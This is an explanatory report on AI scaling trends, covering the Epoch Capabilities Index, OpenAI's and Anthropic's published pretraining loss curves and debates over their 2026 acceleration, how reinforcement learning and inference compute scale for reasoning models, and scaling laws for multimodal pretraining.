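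Companies choose which of these successes to publish. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that scores followed a simple trend on only 39% of tasks. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

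Schaeffer and another group of colleagues worked out in 2024 why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from scale. The probability that a model gives to the right answer tends to rise smoothly with scale. But the model is marked correct only if that probability is higher than the one it gives to each wrong answer offered, and those probabilities change with scale too. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as that of the right one.

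Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws only cover how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. They say users care about new abilities, and no law governs when these appear. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no regularity that should make anyone confident this will continue indefinitely.

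The critics seem right about individual abilities, since no one has a formula for working out from a model's loss which jobs it can do. Their objection is weaker for an average over many tasks, because the flat stretches and jumps in individual task scores partly cancel out. Most forecasters now use such an average.

### One score from many benchmarks

The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks because no single test can compare models released years apart. Early models all score near 0% on a hard test, and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch.

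Psychologists solved a similar problem when they wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. Their method, item response theory, estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Epoch does this with models and benchmarks, assuming that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

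C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. When C equals d, the model should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with d = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 27%, a model at 150 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%.

Epoch fits all the values of C, d and a together, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty. The fit can also compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

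Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit size so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. When the scale launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete about half the time.

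Treating equal gaps on the scale as equal gains requires assuming that curve, much as the meaning of the gap between an IQ of 100 and one of 115 depends on how psychologists built the IQ scale. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers can also report only flattering results, so Epoch adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, and requires at least four benchmarks for each model. A model that excels in only one area may still get a low score, and the index doesn't measure abilities that none of the tests cover.

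### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely compare an index like this with the loss of leading models, because the companies kept it secret. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in support of a proposal that AI developers agree on safety limits based partly on loss. His view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is close to the one behind Mahoney's compression test. He thinks that most of the varied techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress a very large amount of data.

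OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Base models have been pretrained but not trained further. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is in nats per token.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a French news report by Aubard (2026), *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. Recent models score below 0.8, and Pachocki mentions mathematical results from an unnamed model at around 0.76. Losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 mean that the model gives the correct token a (geometric) average probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These losses are far lower than Chinchilla's, but the two aren't comparable because code is more predictable than web text.

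The improvement was very uneven. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

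Seven is a rough estimate. It comes from only 13 models, and METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The slow rate also averages over an uneven decline. Most of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and there was hardly any for a long time afterward.

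Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and is struck by how well loss still matches how models seem to perform in practice. The first claim looks right for 2026. The second is hard to reconcile with the flat stretch, since few people who used GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025 would have called them equally capable. The ECI even rose faster than before during part of that time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier grew by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

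### Why did loss start falling faster?

The most exciting explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If models write the code and run many of the experiments, a company can find improvements to its data and training methods sooner, and loss falls faster. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. Most of the evidence for this explanation is that the timing fits. OpenAI's loss curve alone doesn't show whether AI or a person found a given improvement.

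*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. For about two years OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it had a new model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and could finally make good use of computing power it already had. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was perhaps five or six months, long enough for one of the largest training runs, which take an estimated three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that any alternative has to improve on it.

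GPT-4.5, from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI had therefore already reached this level of loss a year earlier by building a larger model. It then went back to base models with a higher loss, so part of the fall in 2026 only reversed that increase.

More compute surely explains part of the improvement too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help more than anything else. It would show whether loss followed the old curve, meaning OpenAI had simply used more compute, or dropped below it, meaning the methods had improved.

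Working backwards from the loss doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. Even if the corrected Chinchilla exponents apply, which is a generous assumption for a different kind of text, the compute needed to go from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods depends on that minimum. It is about 40 times as much if the minimum is 0.6, and about five times as much if it is 0.3.

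The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry about the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. The graph also may not correct for OpenAI's move from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. Tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to cover more text, which makes each one harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse against GPT-4 than they were, and the flat stretch would look flatter than it was. That would exaggerate the break, but the vocabulary change in 2024 can't have caused the fall in 2026.

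Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov presents some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly. But results on individual datasets correlated less strongly, and OpenAI's is a single dataset from one company.

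Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's account of the size of OpenAI's break, since the company without a long stall had a milder break. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all. That could be due to more compute, AI-assisted research or both.

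If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, because the backlog will run out. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the loss should keep falling as fast as it has, or even faster.

### Why the capability indices show no break

The broad capability indices don't show the speedup that a sevenfold acceleration in loss ought to produce. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changes slope at the corresponding time. On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises.

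They think that models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how well the model uses a large number of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before it answers. Loss measures only prediction, because during the test the model only assigns probabilities to existing text. The indices measure both, because they let models write at length. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mostly from better use of output tokens, and its progress in 2026 came more from better prediction, the loss curve would bend sharply while the indices continued as before.

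This idea fits the flat years very well. It fits 2026 only if gains from using output tokens happened to slow at about the time that gains from prediction sped up. That could have happened, since a company has limited researchers and chips and may have moved some of them to pretraining. But METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

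A simple check would be to have all 13 models answer the same questions without reasoning first. Their scores should follow the loss curve, including the break. If they didn't, the loss measurement would look more suspicious.

A straight-line trend in loss also need not produce a straight-line trend on the ECI. The two scales have different units, and both involve choices made for convenience.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

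Anthropic's reply to Pachocki came from Jared Kaplan, who led the first scaling-law study and is now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by the ECI, but left loss almost unchanged.

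His counterexamples are three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but score about 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only about 137. Ranking the three by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was clearly the most capable.

(The figure for o3 depends on the version of the index. Epoch AI's own table puts it at 147, with a 90% interval of 145 to 149. Epoch refits all its scores when new results come in, which can move old ones slightly. Anthropic also has an internal version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and a page of notes titled *Epoch AI* warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.)

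By Epoch's rule of thumb, a gap of 20 points amounts to four doublings of the time horizon. That would mean o3 could handle tasks about 16 times as long as GPT-4o could, although their base models predicted text almost equally well.

The same three models also provide some evidence that loss predicts ability. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o3's training in long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored about ten points higher, as one would expect from Du and colleagues' findings. Loss ranks models reasonably well only when their later training is similar.

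Ivanov's study estimates how much loss usually misses, which three models are too few to show. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date, using models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in loss.

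The estimate is rougher than the good fit suggests. It is based on only 19 models, and later models tend to have lower loss, so the effect of loss is hard to separate from that of time. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's, for which the share would probably have been more than half between 2023 and 2025.

Still, it gives a sensible middle position between Pachocki and Kaplan. Loss does predict ability, so a forecast that ignored it would lose useful information. But a forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and would have made 2026 look like a much sharper turn than it does on the benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that falling loss doesn't guarantee usefulness, but the surprise for nearly three years was that models became far more useful while their loss barely fell.

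A model can work well even when its loss is terrible. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a token that sometimes comes next, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

None of these measurements helps much in predicting which abilities will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Pachocki extends the graph to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but, as Aubard reports, doesn't know what a model at that level could do.

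## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4o mainly because of two steps that come after pretraining. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, and o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A company can increase the computation used for either step.

### How a reasoning model learns

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give an unusually full public account of the process.

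1. Engineers take a pretrained model and briefly train it on examples of worked reasoning, so that it writes out its working before giving a final answer.
2. They give it a maths problem and have it make 16 separate attempts. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, ignoring the working. A right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.
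4. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each reward. If 4 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt scores +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5.
5. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Each adjustment uses 48 problems, or 768 attempts.

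The reward depends only on the final answer. But an attempt is more likely to reach the right answer if the model happens to check its arithmetic, or drops a hopeless method and tries another, so these habits become more common. Attempts also tend to get longer. In *How well does RL scale*, an online discussion of one of his essays, Toby Ord points out that the average response of DeepSeek's model R1 grew from 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, although DeepSeek did nothing to lengthen it.

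If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The base model therefore has to succeed some of the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can work only if the pretrained model already gives good answers enough probability. In practice, the coding company Cursor found that lowering its model's pretraining loss improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

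### Two kinds of compute

A company pays for reinforcement learning once, when it trains the model, but pays for inference compute, the computation used to run the model, with every answer. It can increase inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or by running several copies in parallel and combining their work.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. One plotted the scores against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each seems to span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33%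 to 66%, and more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

Neither line can stay straight for long, because at 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 80% would pass 100% before the next tenfold increase. Forecasters need to know where each line will bend.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) studying this curve. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 maths problems they had kept out of training, and fitted this formula:

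R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis, and B measures efficiency as the steepness of its climb. With B = 2, about the value for the paper's best recipe, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain while compute grows ninefold. With B = 1, compute must grow 81-fold for the same progress.

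To test the formula, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted performance up to 45,000. These predictions are good, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

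Pretraining researchers would normally fit a power law, which here takes the form R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This curve also has a ceiling, but it has no slow start, and each tenfold increase in compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the ceiling came out at 100%, which implies that enough compute would solve every problem in the set. The pass rate levelled off near 65%. Dropping the data from before 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the S-curve's ceiling was 64.5% in both fits. The two curves nearly coincide at high compute, so the choice between them matters most early in a run, when forecasts are most useful.

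The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so 65% is not the limit of reinforcement learning in general. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A company whose curve flattens can therefore make further gains by changing its model or training setup. Nobody has a law for how fast the ceilings rise, though it would be the most useful one for forecasting.

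It is hard to tell from early training results whether gains will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear trend to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the team continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, the run that used only maths problems stayed closer to the log-linear trend, while the run that mixed in programming problems flattened, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths and much less so for coding and planning.

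Longer extrapolations have worked in video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted the performance of game-playing agents at up to 100 times the compute. They first had to replace the average game score, which does not rise smoothly, with an Elo rating like those used in chess. In one of the two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

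### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord draws a pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's graphs. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes roughly 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. (Taking literally a rise from 33% to 66% per hundredfold increase gives about 4,000 times.) Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of long chains of reasoning, which require more inference compute for every answer.

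Companies could afford such poor returns because they started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Here is what happens to the total if a company keeps multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten and leaves the pretraining alone:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
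|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.04 | – |
| 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 375% | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the cost, and the third multiplies it by almost ten. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive. In the online discussion, he gives the example of a consumer who pays $20 a month, or a little under a dollar a day. A thousandfold increase in inference would cost that person about $1,000 a day, and Ord thinks most people would stop at about $10.

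Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. Ord read his slopes off a few points on unlabelled axes. Better methods can also make the line steeper, and the recipe from Khatri and colleagues produced a slope more than twice as steep as an older standard method's. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs.

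Epoch also argues that the cost of any particular level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. This helps people who are content with last year's abilities more than those who want the most capable models. Epoch grants that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

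One participant in the *How well does RL scale* discussion asked Ord whether xAI could get the same performance from Grok 4 as it was before reinforcement learning by giving it 100 times the inference compute. Presumably it couldn't, because longer thinking stops helping at some point, and reinforcement learning lets a model think for longer before that happens. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, so the disagreement was over who would pay for it. The other participant expected customers to pay much more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems right for businesses, since a company that would otherwise pay a programmer for a week can afford a lot of tokens. Ord's $10 limit is more convincing for people with small everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe.

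Another participant, Jacob, questioned Ord's explanation for the poor returns, which is that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 500 tokens or 9,000, while pretraining gets a signal from every token. A constant disadvantage would only shift the line sideways, so the disadvantage has to grow during training to make the line flatter. Longer attempts can make it grow. If their length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute covers only 10 times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

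Ord estimated that reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining by a power of three, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase (100³) in reinforcement learning. In an exchange of comments, Jacob guessed a power of 1.5 to 2, or a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. Ord seems right that reinforcement learning scales worse, but these estimates differ by up to a factor of 1,000, which is too much to support a precise forecast.

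### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If OpenAI had kept using about 100 times more compute for each generation, GPT-5, released that August, would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5.

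Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new reasoning methods, which made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Companies used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

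OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, good training problems take time to write, and Anthropic was winning customers who wanted help with code. So OpenAI scaled up the later training on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that later training drove all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months. That fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

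### Was it a one-off boost?

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it takes eight months to go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's whole training budget. In September 2025, Epoch thought the tenfold pace could not last much more than a year. On this view, progress sped up in 2024 because companies quickly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they had neglected, and it should slow once reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

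Results from 2026 rule out the simplest version of this argument, that gains stop when reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model built by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had, and the model kept improving on Cursor's own benchmark, most of all on difficult tasks.

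Larger companies report the same pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic sees log-linear gains on many kinds of tasks, not just maths contests, and that the scaling is the same as in pretraining. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains on the training problems and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen in training.

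But Ord already assumed log-linear gains. He predicted that each further gain would take far more compute, and none of these companies gives enough detail to work out how much compute the gains took. Meta does provide some evidence against his view that the benefit comes mainly from longer reasoning. It penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

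If the boost was temporary, the capability indices should have started to flatten in 2026, and they didn't. This is weaker evidence that the boost lasted than it would be if nothing else had changed, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again that year. SemiAnalysis says the company had fixed its pretraining problems. Gains from pretraining may have replaced fading gains from reinforcement learning, keeping the overall trend straight. We can't tell from the indices whether this happened or reinforcement learning kept improving the models.

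Inference compute still has some room to grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold a year as of November 2026. If that continued, capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years, though more users would share it. Some of Ord's scenarios require far more growth than that.

### Tasks that no program can check

This kind of training needs a program that can check whether an answer is right. Such programs exist for much of maths and programming, but none can reliably assess a negotiating strategy or whether a research question is worth a year's work. If skill at checkable problems carries over to work like this, the lack of such programs matters much less.

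Cheng and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of problem does not reliably improve it on others. They trained two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every other task.

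To see why, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the maths training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Those approaches may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample. They propose that training changes how often a model picks each approach it already has, which helps with tasks that suit the favoured approaches and hurts with tasks that need the others.

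The same theory helps with an older question, whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some researchers doubt that it does, because after this training a model often solves more problems on its first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But the result depends on the task. On BoxNet, a puzzle Qwen rarely solved before training, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

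For most work, the first attempt is what matters, because someone who can't check the answers can't find the one good answer among 1,024. But in a search for a mathematical proof, a computer can check every attempt and one success is enough, so a model that has lost rare approaches may be less useful.

These models were small and trained fairly briefly, and leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks. Meta's results on unseen tasks are more encouraging, but Meta could mark those answers for accuracy, so the results don't show much about work that nobody can mark. Companies can also use human experts, as Meta did when it worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data on health, but this is slower and more expensive than having a program mark maths answers in bulk. Epoch AI says that much of the effort since o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning to new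 fields rather than pushing it further in maths and code. If abilities have to be added one field at a time, the speed of progress towards AGI depends partly on how many kinds of work people can turn into scored exercises, which the scaling laws don't cover.

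## Pretraining on images, sound and video as well as text

Most of the models discussed so far learned mainly from text, and there is an old argument that text can't be enough. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Codebreakers can sometimes decipher an unknown language, but only because they already have a first language that they have connected to the world through experience. Harnad thought a computer was in the same position as the dictionary learner, and that its symbols had meaning only for the people who interpreted them.

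Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a system first learns to recognise things such as horses and stripes from what its senses deliver, and to attach names to them. It can then learn "zebra" from a definition that uses those names. He considered neural networks a natural way to learn the recognition. He rejected the shortcut of building the symbol system first and then plugging in a camera, because he thought its supporters badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to.

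Others think that a machine needs a body as well as senses. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) presents a version of this view in which even the right behaviour is not enough, because the agent has to live in an environment that its own bodily experience has made meaningful to it.

Engineers have trained networks on pictures, sound and video together with text, mostly for practical reasons. The results show whether the extra data makes a model more capable, including at text-only tasks, but they can't settle what symbols mean.

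### From pixels to tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so engineers first have to cut images and sounds into pieces. A colour image 256 pixels square consists of 196,608 numbers, too many to handle one at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a separate network that divides the image into 1,024 small squares and replaces each with the closest match from a learned list of 8,192 standard pieces. For speech, another network produces 50 tokens a second from a list of 2,000. The main model then predicts the next piece of an image or sound as it would the next piece of a word, and a decoder can turn its predictions back into an image.

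The other common method doesn't use a list of standard patches. The models in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) split each image into 256 patches and multiply the 588 colour values in each patch by a learned matrix, which gives a vector the same length as a text token's. This avoids rounding every patch to a standard one. But without a list of possible patches, the model can't assign each one a probability, so these models take in images and write only text.

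### Late fusion and early fusion

Most multimodal models use late fusion. Engineers use a small layer to join a pretrained language model to a pretrained image encoder, which is a network that turns pictures into vectors. They then train the combination on pictures and text. In early fusion, they train one network on all the types of data from the start, with no separate encoder.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 early-fusion and late-fusion models, with 300 million to 4 billion parameters in use for each token. They trained the late-fusion models from scratch too, to isolate the effect of where the two streams meet, which was very small. Loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.049 for both kinds, close to the C^−0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about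 pictures, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% and its late-fusion counterpart 46.8%.

The exponent relating loss to compute also varied little with the mixture of data, staying between 0.046 and 0.049 across four mixtures of captioned images, documents with pictures and plain text. Within one mixture, ten times the compute lowered the loss on captions by about 13% and on plain text by about 9%. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.6%.

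Developers usually choose late fusion because it reuses existing models. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much multimodal data to match the loss of one that started from a trained language model. Shukor and colleagues made a similar comparison with a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but could need up to a trillion on plain text and mixed documents. These results are consistent once the cost of training the original language model is included. Reusing a good language model saves a lot for a company that already owns one, but a company starting from nothing has to pay for the text training either way.

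Many newer models also use a sparse design called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network come in several versions, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets engineers add parameters without adding much computation. Shukor and colleagues used eight experts and sent each token to one. Their sparse models had a lower loss than ordinary (dense) ones with the same number of active parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Many experts came to handle mostly images or mostly text, and letting the router learn this division worked better than imposing it.

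### Do two kinds of data help each other?

A network that learns from speech and text might use what it learns from one to predict the other. It also has to fit both into the same parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data to find out which effect wins, and added both to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

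The first part is the average loss of two separate models, each with N parameters and trained on its own kind of data, D₁ or D₂. S is the most that combining the two kinds of data can lower this loss. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. All five constants are specific to the pair. Suppose that S is 0.10 and competition adds 0.15 in a small model, so that joint training raises the loss by 0.05. If competition adds only 0.06 in a larger model trained on more data, joint training lowers the loss by 0.04. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the break-even point the competition barrier.

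For speech and text, they predicted that the model needing the least compute to reach the barrier would have about 28 billion parameters and train on 45 billion tokens, using only about 1% of Chinchilla's compute. They based this prediction on models with at most 6.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. They tested the prediction on only this one pair of modalities.

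The formula can't be right at every scale. If part of the loss on speech is irreducible, no amount of text can remove it, but the formula subtracts S from that part too.

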